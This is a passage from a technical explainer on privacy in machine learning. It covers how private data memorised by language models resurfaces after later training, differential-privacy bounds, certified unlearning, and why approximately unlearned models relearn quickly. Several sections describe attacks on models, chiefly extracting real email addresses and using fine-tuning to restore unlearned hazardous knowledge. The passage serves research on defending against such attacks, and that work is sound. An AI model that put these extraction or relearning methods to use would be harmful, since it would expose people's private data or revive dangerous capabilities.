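Much of the fading seems to come from randomness that the attacker doesn't know. Jagielski and colleagues worked this out for a simple model that estimates an average. Suppose the first step uses either the value v or the value −v, and k steps on random data follow. In one dimension, a standard measure of the difference between the two possible results, the Rényi divergence, is at most

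2αv² / (kσ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the ordinary data and α selects a version of the measure. The limit shrinks as k grows and is larger for unusual values of v. But an attacker who knows all the other data and their exact order can repeat the training with and without the target record and see which result matches the actual model. In a test on a small model, such an attacker was still 97 percent accurate at the end of training, long after the model was last trained on the record.

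Some traces never fade. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case in which a program had to sort three clusters of points into two groups. A single unusual point determined which clusters the program merged, and adding more data didn't reverse this.

The order of training data also affects what language models memorise. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same test passages at different stages. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, tests on the final model detected no memorisation. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training. Basic composition can't reflect this difference because it gives the same total privacy loss whatever the order.

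These tests rely on known attacks, so unlike a differential privacy guarantee, they can't rule out that a better attack would still find a trace of the memorised facts.

### Addresses that surfaced later

Later training can also make memorised text easier to extract. Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Latent Memories* that some sequences a model didn't seem to have memorised at first could be extracted later in training, although the model never saw them again.

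Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, followed this process with real email addresses from Enron, a US energy company whose internal emails became public through a federal investigation. The researchers inserted each address exactly once into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned several language models on the result. Their main model was GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training, had each copy continue 25,000 snippets of web text, and searched the output for addresses from the training data.

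Some addresses were extractable from the first copy of the model saved after it had seen them (immediate memorisation). Only some of these remained extractable from later copies. Up to a third of the memorised addresses became extractable only in a later copy. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and towards the end of training it was about three times as common as immediate memorisation.

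Borkar and colleagues tested whether these addresses were bound to become extractable eventually. They took four of them, returned to the point where the model had first seen each one, and repeated the next stretch of training seven times with different text. An address became extractable in about 36 percent of the repeats, so the later text made a difference, but no single batch was necessary.

Later training seems to bring back an address mainly when the new data contains text that resembles it. A model trained once on john.mccarthy@gmail.com may start to produce it after training on text about other people called John or McCarthy. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 cases of assisted memorisation across their runs. They removed from the later training data the text that overlapped with the names in those addresses, and repeated that part of the training. Only 10 of the 177 addresses were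 then extractable.

Some of the 177 would probably have stayed hidden after any change to the text. If about 36 percent resurface with entirely fresh text, as in the replay test, about 63 of them would have come out, far more than the ten. But the replay test used only four addresses, so it is a weak basis for comparison. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye offer a possible explanation in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*. They found that language models memorise by combining information from similar sequences, and that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy.

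In Ruth's case, the overlapping text might be the files of new patients with similar names or prescriptions. The clinic wouldn't notice a problem with those files, because none mentions her.

Retraining from scratch has similar side effects. When Borkar and colleagues added more people's addresses to the dataset and repeated the fine-tuning, addresses already in the data became easier to extract, in one case by a factor of more than seven. They also removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and found new addresses in the output. It took four rounds before the same test found nothing more. Repeating the training without removing anything revealed fewer addresses, so chance doesn't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start.

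One patient's request for deletion could therefore expose another patient. With differentially private training, the model might still reveal more about Ruth when other people's records are added or removed. But the limit set by her ε would stay the same, because the definition covers every possible set of other records.

### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Companies use it to improve a model's reasoning, often after other training is complete.

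Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested whether reinforcement learning could also bring out memorised private facts. They trained three models that had already memorised some Enron email addresses on 1,052 factual questions with short answers, none involving an email address. They describe the questions as free of personal information, but one of their examples asks for a person's birthday. The training therefore rewarded models for recalling details about people, which may have made this kind of leak more likely than training on a subject such as mathematics would.

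They then tested recall of 200 real employees' email addresses, leaving out any that followed an obvious pattern such as firstname.lastname. An address counted as recalled if it appeared in any of several attempts. In a separate test, they prompted the model for addresses without naming anyone.

| Model | Recalled before (out of 200) | Recalled after (out of 200) | Real addresses listed before | Real addresses listed after |
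|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 15.5 percent of addresses before training and 37.0 percent after. Recall stayed at zero for the addresses of 100 invented people, and about 82 percent of the addresses the model listed were real both before and after training. If training had only made the model invent more addresses, the share that were real should have fallen.

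Fewer refusals do not explain the models' increased recall. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.8 percent of the requests both before and after training. Qwen3-8B refused slightly less often, with its rate falling from 86 to 81 percent, but its recall increased tenfold. Its score on a short general-knowledge test also stayed within its usual range. A developer who checked only refusals and general ability before releasing the new version would probably have missed the leak.

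The figures come from the point in training where recall was highest, so a developer who stopped at another point would probably see a smaller increase. The largest model had the largest absolute increase, but the three models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause. The invented addresses are also an imperfect comparison because they combined a fragment of a name with arbitrary digits, which may be harder to guess than a real address with an unusual pattern. A stronger test would compare the same real addresses in two models, only one of which was trained on them.

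### The same update with and without prior exposure

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran that comparison on GPT-2 Medium, an older and much smaller language model. They had trained one version on 100 target addresses and a matched version without them. They had also trained the first version on unrelated Wikipedia text, which lowered its recall of the addresses.

They then added the same adapter, a small set of extra weights, to both versions. They had produced the adapter with a short round of fine-tuning on examples that the exposed model generated, and they supplied no true addresses.

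| Version of the model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen the addresses | 13% | 13% |

The unexposed model's 13 percent is the guessing rate. It is well above zero because Li and colleagues derived the people's names from their addresses, so a model can sometimes work back from a name to the address. If the adapter had improved guessing in general, or had contained the answers itself, the unexposed model should have improved too. However, Li and colleagues trained the adapter on the exposed model and then transferred it, so it may have worked less well on the unexposed model for technical reasons.

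The examples used to train the adapter could include the target people's names, and the exposed model sometimes generated a correct address. Li and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the fine-tuning examples involved only other people and contained none of the target addresses. Recovery still rose from 42 to 57 percent in GPT-2 Medium and from 55 to 69 percent in GPT-2 Large. Of their tests, this one most closely matches the clinic's situation, where later training never mentions Ruth.

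The effect depends heavily on the kind of fact. Li and colleagues tested invented names paired with addresses made of random characters. The model recovered 95 percent of the addresses at first, 1 percent after training on unrelated text, and 2 percent after the attempt to revive them. With real addresses from outside Enron, recovery rose only from 46.0 to 46.7 percent after the attempt. Fine-tuning on real private examples raised it to 81 percent in the same setting, so an attacker could recover far more than the first attempt did.

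Prior unlearning also made a difference. Li and colleagues applied negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method, at two strengths. Recovery then went from 71.0 to 71.3 percent at one strength and stayed at 32 percent at the other. They tested only this method on one model, and the result doesn't cover further training on the removed facts themselves.

It's hard to say which of these cases is most like Ruth's. Her name gives no clue to her diagnosis, just as an invented name gives no clue to a random address. But the model can produce a common word like "diabetes" more easily than a string of random characters, and the rest of her file contains many clues to the diagnosis. Experiments on email addresses therefore can't establish how often a diagnosis would resurface.

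### Why the post-processing rule still holds

Further computation can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee unless it uses the protected data again, a property known as the post-processing rule. An extraction rate that more than doubles after training on harmless questions doesn't contradict this rule, because the developers of these models hadn't trained them with differential privacy, so there was no guarantee to weaken.

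More generally, training that doesn't use Ruth's record can't add information about what her record contained. It can only make the information already in the weights easier or harder to extract. An employer with a copy of the clinic's January weights could train that copy further on other data and then ask it about Ruth, which is itself an attack on the January model. So if the clinic's February training makes the diagnosis easy to extract, the employer could have got the same result in January by training on similar data.

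A low extraction rate in January therefore showed only that one set of questions had failed to extract the diagnosis, which could still have been in the model.

The difference matters most if the employer can only send questions to the clinic's model, because it then has to wait for the clinic to train the model further. The diagnosis might stay hidden for eight months and come out in the ninth, after an update that had nothing to do with Ruth, and nobody could predict that date from a privacy budget.

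With differentially private training, the guarantee already covers "train further, then ask", because the whole attack is a computation on the January weights. Suppose a model trained without her record would guess the fact 13 percent of the time after the same later training, like the unexposed model in *Sleeping Secrets*. If δ is negligible, applying the definition to both right and wrong guesses gives these limits:

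| ε for the January training | Highest possible success rate, whatever training follows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% |
| 1 | 35.3% |
| 2 | 88.2% |

At ε = 0.1, later training could raise the success rate from 13 to 14.4 percent at most, so a large revival is impossible. An increase to 63 percent would require an ε of at least ln(63/13), or about 1.6. These limits apply only if the clinic chooses its later training data without using Ruth's record, which rules out picking new patients because they resemble her. If her diagnosis appears in several records, the ε in the table has to cover all of them together.

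The same ε protects a fact much better if the fact is hard to guess. *VaultGemma* has an ε of 2.0 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion for each sequence of text. If one sequence contains a long random password, a model trained without that sequence would practically never produce the password. Multiplying that tiny probability by e², or 7.4, still gives almost zero, so the chance of reviving the password is at most about δ, or 1 in 9 billion. If the sequence appeared seven times in the data, the group rule would raise that limit to about 1 in 50,000. A diagnosis of diabetes is much easier to guess, so the clinic would need a far smaller ε to keep later training from noticeably reviving Ruth's.

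## Certified unlearning and what it guarantees under later training

Suppose Ruth asks the clinic to remove her file from a model it has already trained without noise. Certified unlearning changes the model's weights and comes with a proof that the result is statistically close to a model never trained on her file. The same proof limits how much easier it is for later training to bring back her diagnosis in the unlearned model than in the one never trained on it.

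### The definition

Let D be the clinic's dataset, F the forget set (here, Ruth's file) and R the retain set, which is everything else. A training procedure A turns D into a model A(D). An unlearning procedure U takes that model, the dataset and the forget set, and puts out new weights. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call U an (ε, δ)-unlearning procedure for A if there is a reference procedure Ā, which never receives F, such that for every D, every F and every set S of possible models,

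Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Ā(R) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Retraining from scratch on R satisfies this with ε = δ = 0, but it costs as much as training the model in the first place.

The definition doesn't fix the reference procedure, Ā. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a model retrained on R and then put through the same unlearning steps as the actual model. They never have to build this reference model because it appears only in the proof. If the unlearning steps add a lot of noise, the reference model is noisy too, so being close to it doesn't show that the unlearned model is accurate. Even a procedure that ignores its input and outputs random weights satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0, because Ā can do the same. The clinic therefore has to measure the unlearned model's accuracy separately.

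### How it differs from differential privacy

Certified unlearning uses the same inequality as differential privacy but applies it to fewer comparisons. Differential privacy compares every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it protects all the clinic's patients, including those who never ask to have their data removed. Certified unlearning compares two ways of producing a model for the same retain set, so it only has to hide the data the clinic removed.

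A certificate can therefore need much less noise than differential privacy, as *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows with medians. Suppose the clinic publishes its patients' median score on a test that runs from 0 to 500. Differential privacy has to allow for a dataset with a huge gap in the middle, where one extra record could move the median by 250 points. But if the scores next to the clinic's actual median are 0.2 points away, one extra record can move it by at most 0.1, and noise on that scale is enough for unlearning one record.

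Differential privacy can't use this shortcut because, if the amount of noise depends on the data, it can reveal which dataset the clinic has. With unlearning, both sides of the comparison have the same retain set, so they get the same amount of noise.

A model trained with differential privacy already meets the unlearning definition for any single record. For k records, the group rule raises its ε to kε, so large forget sets need far more noise. Koloskova and colleagues compared private training with their own unlearning method on images in 100 categories. The unlearning method reached 60 percent accuracy after 32 epochs (passes through the data) at ε = 1. The privately trained model never got above 20 percent within 50 epochs, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

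Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, worked out how many records a developer can delete this way before the model's expected error rises by more than α. They studied convex problems, in which the error has no misleading local minimum for training to get stuck in. With n records and d weights, the number is

m ≈ nεα / √(d ln(1/δ))

up to a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of weights halves it. No method that stores only the trained model can do better in the worst case, though methods that also keep some information about the training data can.

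### A cap on relearning

Suppose the clinic unlearns Ruth's file and then trains the model on new patients for a year. Let g stand for everything that happens after unlearning: the later training, the employer's questions and the employer's verdict on whether the model has linked Ruth to diabetes. Since g is a computation on the unlearned weights, the proof of the post-processing rule carries over and gives

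Pr[unlearned model relearns] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model relearns] + δ

Huang and Canonne prove this rule for methods that store only the model. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states it for any two random outcomes that are (ε, δ)-close.

If the reference model has a 2 percent chance of relearning the fact, then with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the unlearned model's chance is at most 2.718 × 2% + 0.001%, or about 5.4 percent. When the reference model's chance is high, applying the inequality to the chance of not relearning gives a tighter upper bound.

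| Chance that the reference model relearns | Cap at ε = 0.1 | Cap at ε = 1 | Cap at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 22.1% | 54.4% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 96.3% | 98.6% |

The cap holds even if the later data contain the forget set. Suppose Ruth comes back for treatment and the clinic trains both models on a new copy of her file. The inequality still applies, but the baseline may rise from 2 to 90 percent. The certificate limits the unlearned model's head start over a model that never trained on the original file, but both can still learn the fact from the new copy.

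The baseline is also high if a model can infer the fact from other people's data. And if the clinic unlearns 50 documents about making an illegal drug but keeps 500 others on the subject, a model never trained on those 50 could also explain how to make the drug.

The definition also sets a minimum chance of relearning. With a baseline of 90 percent and ε = 1, the unlearned model has at least a 72.8 percent chance of relearning. A certificate with a small ε therefore rules out making dangerous knowledge harder to relearn than if the model had never seen it, which some developers may hope unlearning will do.

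The inequality comes closer than a privacy budget to predicting how long the fact stays hidden, because it applies separately to each length of later training. Suppose never-exposed models learn the fact within six months 2 percent of the time, and within a year 10 percent of the time. At ε = 1, the caps for the unlearned model are 5.4 and 27.2 percent. The ε is set when the clinic unlearns, and further training doesn't add to it. But the clinic has to know how quickly never-exposed models learn the fact. The direct way to find out is to train such a model and watch, which is the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

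An attacker can also try many kinds of later training and keep whichever works best. The cap still applies if the whole search is treated as one procedure and the baseline comes from the same search. If one attempt on a never-exposed model succeeds 2 percent of the time, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds 87 percent of the time, and the cap at ε = 1 is then 95 percent.

The probabilities average over all the random choices in training and unlearning, so a single unlearned model can differ from a single retrained one. Hsu and colleagues looked for such differences by making tiny changes to forgotten pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. For more than 7 percent of the forgotten pictures, an unlearned model could still recognise an altered version when a retrained model could not. This doesn't break the inequality, which limits how often unlearned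 models as a group recognise a picture. But the clinic releases a single model, and a certificate doesn't guarantee that it will agree with any given retrained model on every input.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues' own method works on any neural network, however the developer trained it. The clinic would take these steps:

1. Treat the weights as one long list of numbers and, if the list's length as a vector is more than C₀, shrink it to C₀.
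2. Compute the gradient on a batch from the retain set and clip it to length C₁.
3. Move the weights a small step against the gradient, pull them slightly towards zero, and add normally distributed noise to each one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proof gives the desired ε and δ.
5. Fine-tune the model on the retain set in the ordinary way, without noise or clipping.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

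θ_new = θ_old − γ × (clipped gradient + λ × θ_old) + noise

Here γ is the step size and λ sets the strength of the pull towards zero. We can see why this removes Ruth's influence by comparing the model with a second one that never saw her file but goes through the same steps. After step 1, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. The pull towards zero then multiplies this distance by 1 − γλ at every step, while the clipped gradients can add at most 2γC₁ per step. The noise makes the remaining difference harder to detect.

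In one run, C₀ was 20, C₁ was 10, γ was 0.01 and λ was 50. The two models could start up to 40 apart, and each step halved the distance and then added at most 0.2. After 30 steps they could be at most about 0.4 apart, so the noise needed to mask a gap of about 0.4 instead of 40.

Noise can do the job without the pull towards zero, if the clinic spreads it over enough steps. With λ = 0, a noise variance of

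σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

per weight is enough for T steps. More steps at first reduce the noise needed in each, because the noise accumulates while the starting distance stays the same. Beyond T = C₀/(γC₁), more steps make things worse, because the gradients have had too many chances to push the models apart.

Step 5 doesn't weaken the certificate, because of the post-processing rule. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of step in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, for a network of devices that train together without pooling their data. They found that one round of fine-tuning was enough to match a fully retrained model.

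The model needs fine-tuning after this much noise. In the run with 30 noisy steps, the image classifier's accuracy fell to almost zero, then overtook that of a model retraining from scratch within about one epoch. The table shows how many epochs each method needed on CIFAR-10, with a network of about 20,000 weights, a forget set of 10 percent of the data, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. "One dose of noise" means adding all the noise at once and then fine-tuning.

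| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | One dose of noise | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning took about 33 percent fewer epochs than retraining at the lowest accuracy target, 44 percent fewer at the middle one and 23 percent fewer at the highest. Even 50 percent accuracy is low for this task. With a larger network pretrained on public images, noisy fine-tuning of the last few layers reached 85 percent accuracy, but it was only 10 percent faster than retraining those layers.

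The noise also does more damage in larger networks. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d, while the clipped gradient is at most C₁ long for any d. Going from 20,000 weights to 5 million makes the noise about 16 times longer. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran the method on a small vision transformer, and its accuracy fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent and hadn't recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

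The proposed remedy is to divide the weights into blocks and treat one block at a time while freezing the rest. Each block gets as much noise per weight as before, and the privacy losses of the blocks add up to the same total. But no single step disturbs the whole network, so the model has a better chance of staying useful.

They also replaced the worst-case starting distance, 2C₀, with an estimate of the actual distance between the original model and a retrained one. With both changes, they made a classifier forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. It scored 83.4 percent on test pictures, compared with 86.1 percent for a retrained model. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 for retraining. An attack to detect the forgotten pictures did no better on the unlearned model than on the retrained one.

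The weak point is the estimate, which Dolgova and Stich got by training ten pairs of models, one model in each pair with some of the data and the other without it. That takes far more computation than retraining once, so it is worthwhile only if the clinic can reuse the estimate for many similar deletions. Ten pairs are also too few for a guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵. Even if all ten distances fall below the estimate, as many as 26 percent of future pairs might exceed it (at 95 percent confidence). Dolgova and Stich therefore describe their certificate as conditional on the estimate. If the estimate later turns out to be too low, the clinic can recalculate ε for the model it already has, without unlearning again.

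### Retraining in disguise

The original method's proof works for any starting weights of limited length, whatever algorithm produced them. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves that no method with a proof this general can do better than retraining.

The argument uses a trick algorithm. Pick some record x that isn't in the clinic's data. The trick algorithm trains normally unless x is in its dataset, in which case it puts out a blank model with every weight at zero. A certificate that holds for all training algorithms has to hold for this one, in both of these cases:

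- The clinic trains on its real data, gets a normal model and unlearns Ruth's file.
- The clinic adds x to its data, gets a blank model and unlearns both Ruth's file and x.

Unlearning from the trained model and unlearning from a blank one use the same retain set, so both results must be close to the same reference model, and therefore to each other. This means the procedure could have produced any useful knowledge in the final model without the trained weights. Gunn calls such methods "re-training in disguise".

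Dolgova and Stich reach a similar conclusion by considering accuracy. Suppose noisy fine-tuning from the trained model misses its accuracy target after a certain number of steps in 5 percent of runs. At ε = 1, the certificate implies that the same steps from a blank model would miss it in at most about 13.6 percent of runs. So if 10 epochs are usually enough to reach 40 percent accuracy after unlearning, they should usually be enough from a blank start too. The 18 epochs in the table would then show that the ordinary retraining recipe was slow, not that the old weights had saved work.

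Neither argument rules out faster certified unlearning, because both apply only to proofs that ignore how the developer trained the model. A proof can use more information. Dolgova and Stich, for example, use the measured distance between the original and retrained models. For convex problems, a developer can prove that these models are close, because each is near the single best solution for almost the same data. No one has a comparable proof for large language models, whose training is not convex.

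### When deletion requests keep coming

Other patients will probably ask too. Suppose the clinic unlearns Ruth's file in January and another patient's in February. The January result is close to a model that never saw Ruth's file. The February result is close to what the clinic would have got by unlearning the second file from a model that never saw Ruth's, which is in turn close to a model that never saw either file. Each step can weaken the guarantee by another factor of e^ε.

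Huang and Canonne prove that handling k deletion requests in a row gives a total ε of at most kε, with a total δ of δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Their theorem covers methods that leave the model unchanged when there is no deletion request. With ε = 0.1 and one request a month, a year of requests brings the total ε to 1.2 and multiplies δ by about 22. For a fact with a 2 percent baseline, the relearning cap rises from 2.2 to 6.6 percent. The guarantee therefore weakens as basic composition describes, but with the number of deletion requests rather than the number of retrainings. If the method can handle all twelve files at once, the clinic could keep the total ε at 0.1 by processing the requests together at the end of the year, but Ruth would have to wait until then.

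Errors can also accumulate, because each update starts from the last approximate result. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this for convex models, such as logistic regression, in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*. They updated the models with Newton steps, which use the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate where its minimum is and move there. They proved that, with high probability, a few steps per deletion keep the accumulated error under control, even if the developer eventually deletes a fixed share of the dataset.

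| What the developer keeps between deletions | Steps needed to certify each release separately | Steps needed to certify the whole series of releases |
|---|---|---|
| The unpublished weights, without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published weights, with noise | 2 | 3 |

Certifying each release separately doesn't protect against someone who collects them all. To certify a series of T releases at the same level of error, the developer has to add √T times as much noise to each, or about 17 times as much for 300 deletions.

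In a simulation with 1,200 records, Shang and colleagues deleted 300 of them one by one, keeping only the published weights and certifying the whole series. At the 300th deletion, the starting weights' distance from the exactly retrained model was on average about 3,300 times the method's limit. After one Newton step it was 139 times the limit, and by the end it was well within it. Part of this follows from the method's design, since it keeps going until it passes an accuracy test.

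Keeping unpublished weights saves computation, but the relearning cap may then no longer apply. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) calls unlearning "perfect" if the certificate covers everything the developer keeps, not just what it publishes. With weaker forms of unlearning, Ruth's influence may survive in the unpublished weights. If the clinic starts its next round of training from those weights, the later model isn't computed from the certified one, so the cap doesn't apply. To keep the cap, the clinic would have to start from the noisy weights it published.

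Most of these results also assume that people's deletion requests don't depend on earlier models. Suppose the January model reveals Ruth's diabetes, and her sister, worried about her own privacy, asks the clinic to delete her file. Even if the clinic deletes both files and retrains perfectly, the absence of the sister's file still reflects Ruth's diagnosis. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to Chourasia and Shah (2023), whose definition of unlearning does cover such requests. But that definition is so strict that it rules out publishing an exact total and updating it after each deletion. Shang and colleagues leave such requests for future work.

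### Old snapshots

If an employer downloaded the January weights before the clinic unlearned Ruth's file, unlearning can't change that copy. An attacker who has it doesn't need to make the new model relearn anything.

Even if neither model reveals her diagnosis alone, the two together might. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which each record is a string of bits. A program ignores its data and publishes a random string, such as 0110. When Ruth asks it to delete her record, 1010, it flips the published bits wherever her record has a 1 and publishes the result, 1100. Each published string is random on its own, so the second one meets the unlearning definition with ε = δ = 0. But anyone who has both strings can recover her whole record from which bits changed.

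Real models leak less neatly, but for the same reason. The certificate compares the unlearned model with a reference model, and it doesn't cover an observer who can compare the unlearned model with its predecessor. The relearning cap has the same gap, because it fails if later training uses both the old and new snapshots.

Neel and colleagues close the gap for convex models by adding fresh noise to every model before publishing it. The models before and after a deletion are then jointly (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring δ, an employer who has both could raise a 10 percent suspicion about Ruth to at most about 12 percent. This works only if the clinic adds noise from the start, so adding it in February is too late if the clinic published an ordinary model in January. Heinzler and colleagues mention that the clinic could instead train the first model with enough noise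 that it never has to release a second.

### People who stay in the data

Deleting one person's record can expose someone else. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a program publishes the median of a dataset, choosing the lower of the two middle values when the number of records is even. Suppose five patients have blood sugar readings of 5.1, 5.6, 6.0, 6.4 and 7.2, so the clinic publishes 6.0. If the patient with 7.2 has her record deleted, the clinic recalculates the median from the remaining four records and publishes 5.6, which is another patient's exact reading.

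An exact median reveals someone's reading even before any deletion, so Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that a program can carry out once with differential privacy, but that reveals nearly the whole dataset if the program keeps redoing it after deletions. The attacker plants dummy records in the data, and the number of dummies determines which batch of questions about the real records the program has to answer approximately. One batch reveals little, but each time the attacker deletes a few dummies, the program has to answer a new one. With enough approximate answers, the attacker can reconstruct the data, much as the employer could by asking about random groups of colleagues. The attacker needs very few dummies compared with the number of people exposed.

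No one would set this task in practice, but it proves that perfect retraining, which unlearning tries to imitate, can be unsafe for everyone whose data remains. The attack would fail if every release were differentially private and the clinic counted them all against one privacy budget, but for some tasks the noise would make the answers useless.

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition meant to protect the people who remain. It requires that anyone with the first release and the deleted records could convincingly imitate all the later releases without any other data. The later releases then can't reveal anything new about the other patients. For instance, the clinic could publish a total with noise that makes it differentially private, then subtract each departing patient's exact value. This protects everyone who stays without fresh noise after each deletion, but it doesn't protect Ruth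 from a differencing attack when she leaves. Cohen and colleagues treat that as a separate risk, which people should be free to accept when they ask for deletion.

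## Why most unlearned models relearn quickly

No one has a practical certificate for a large language model, so developers use approximate unlearning. They change a trained model until it does badly on tests about the forget set, without proving that the knowledge is gone. For example, suppose the clinic's model can explain how to turn a common medicine into an illegal drug. The clinic collects 1,000 documents on the subject and trains the model to do badly on them until it fails every question about the drug. In most published experiments of this kind, a little more training brings back much of the knowledge, sometimes even when that training includes no documents from the forget set.

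### Three families of methods

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. A language model's loss on a text is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. Ordinary training lowers the loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the training has no natural stopping point. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, note that gradient ascent often diverges and leaves a model incoherent. Developers therefore usually protect the retain set with a second term, and minimise

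−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where α sets how much the retain set counts.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Li and colleagues applied to email addresses, treats the forget set as a list of answers the model should stop preferring. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The penalty is

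(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

for a constant β that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1, and the penalty pushes the text's log-probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. Later the push is only 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong. With β = 1, it has dropped to about 2 percent by the time the text is a hundredth as likely as before. The model is less likely to collapse, but the push never quite reaches zero and doesn't aim at any particular result.

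Other methods work on the model's internal representations. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, h(t), for every token t. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u and a size c, and penalises

‖h(t) − c·u‖²

for every token in the forget set, while keeping the representations of other text as they were. When someone asks the clinic's model about the drug, the later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a sensible answer.

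None of these formulas includes the never-exposed model, which unlearning is supposed to imitate. A never-exposed model would answer a four-option question about the drug correctly about a quarter of the time. If an unlearned model reliably scores below that, its weights must still hold some information about which answer is correct.

### What each kind of later training can reveal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should have the same distribution in both cases. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

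I(U(θ); Y) = 0

No one can measure this directly in a large model, but later training can show that unlearning failed. The strength of that evidence depends on the data used in the later training.

| Later training data | What a never-exposed model would learn | Evidence of incomplete removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated data | Nothing about the forgotten subject | Any clear recovery |
| Part of the forget set | That part, and whatever follows from it | Recovery of other facts that don't follow from it |
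| All of the forget set | All of it | Faster learning than in a never-exposed model |

In all three cases, a failure to recover the knowledge proves little, because different data or longer training might succeed.

Training on the whole forget set is the hardest test to interpret. If the clinic's model relearns everything in 200 steps, the clinic can't tell whether the knowledge was still there or whether a model that never had it would learn just as fast. Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because some methods make fine-tuning slower in general (Deeb and Roger). The test works when researchers have a proper comparison. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that trained on German and lost it after switching to another language. They relearned German in fewer steps than similar models whose lost language was English. The advantage disappeared when the researchers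 removed the effect of the earliest layers, so the traces of German were probably there.

Deeb and Roger prefer to train on part of the forget set, using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They divided each set of multiple-choice questions into five parts of 157 questions and made Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, unlearn all five. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Then they retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. For comparison, they retrained the original model the same way. With every method, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy on facts the model had learned in its original training.

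The 88 percent figure slightly overstates how much knowledge the model recovers, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent on four-option questions, 88 percent of that is 52.8 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the relearned model regains about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also warn that an unlearning method may look more robust than it is when it is tested on facts the model was taught by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Many benchmarks teach invented facts this way.

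An unlearned model can relearn from very little data. In one example from *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a model that had unlearned dangerous biology with NPO gave harmful answers again after one pass through 20 to 60 forgotten examples.

### The image-classifier experiment

Training on unrelated data gives the clearest evidence, but it is hard to say what counts as unrelated for a language model, which might work out how to make the drug from ordinary chemistry. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* by using image classifiers. These are small enough to retrain from scratch, so the researchers could compare each unlearned model with one that was never trained on the data to be forgotten.

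Their main experiment used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. It went as follows:

1. Train the network on all the pictures for 300 epochs.
2. Choose 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that category, as the forget set.
3. Unlearn them for 100 epochs, using one of about a dozen methods.
4. Fine-tune the result for 10 epochs on the other 49,500 pictures only.
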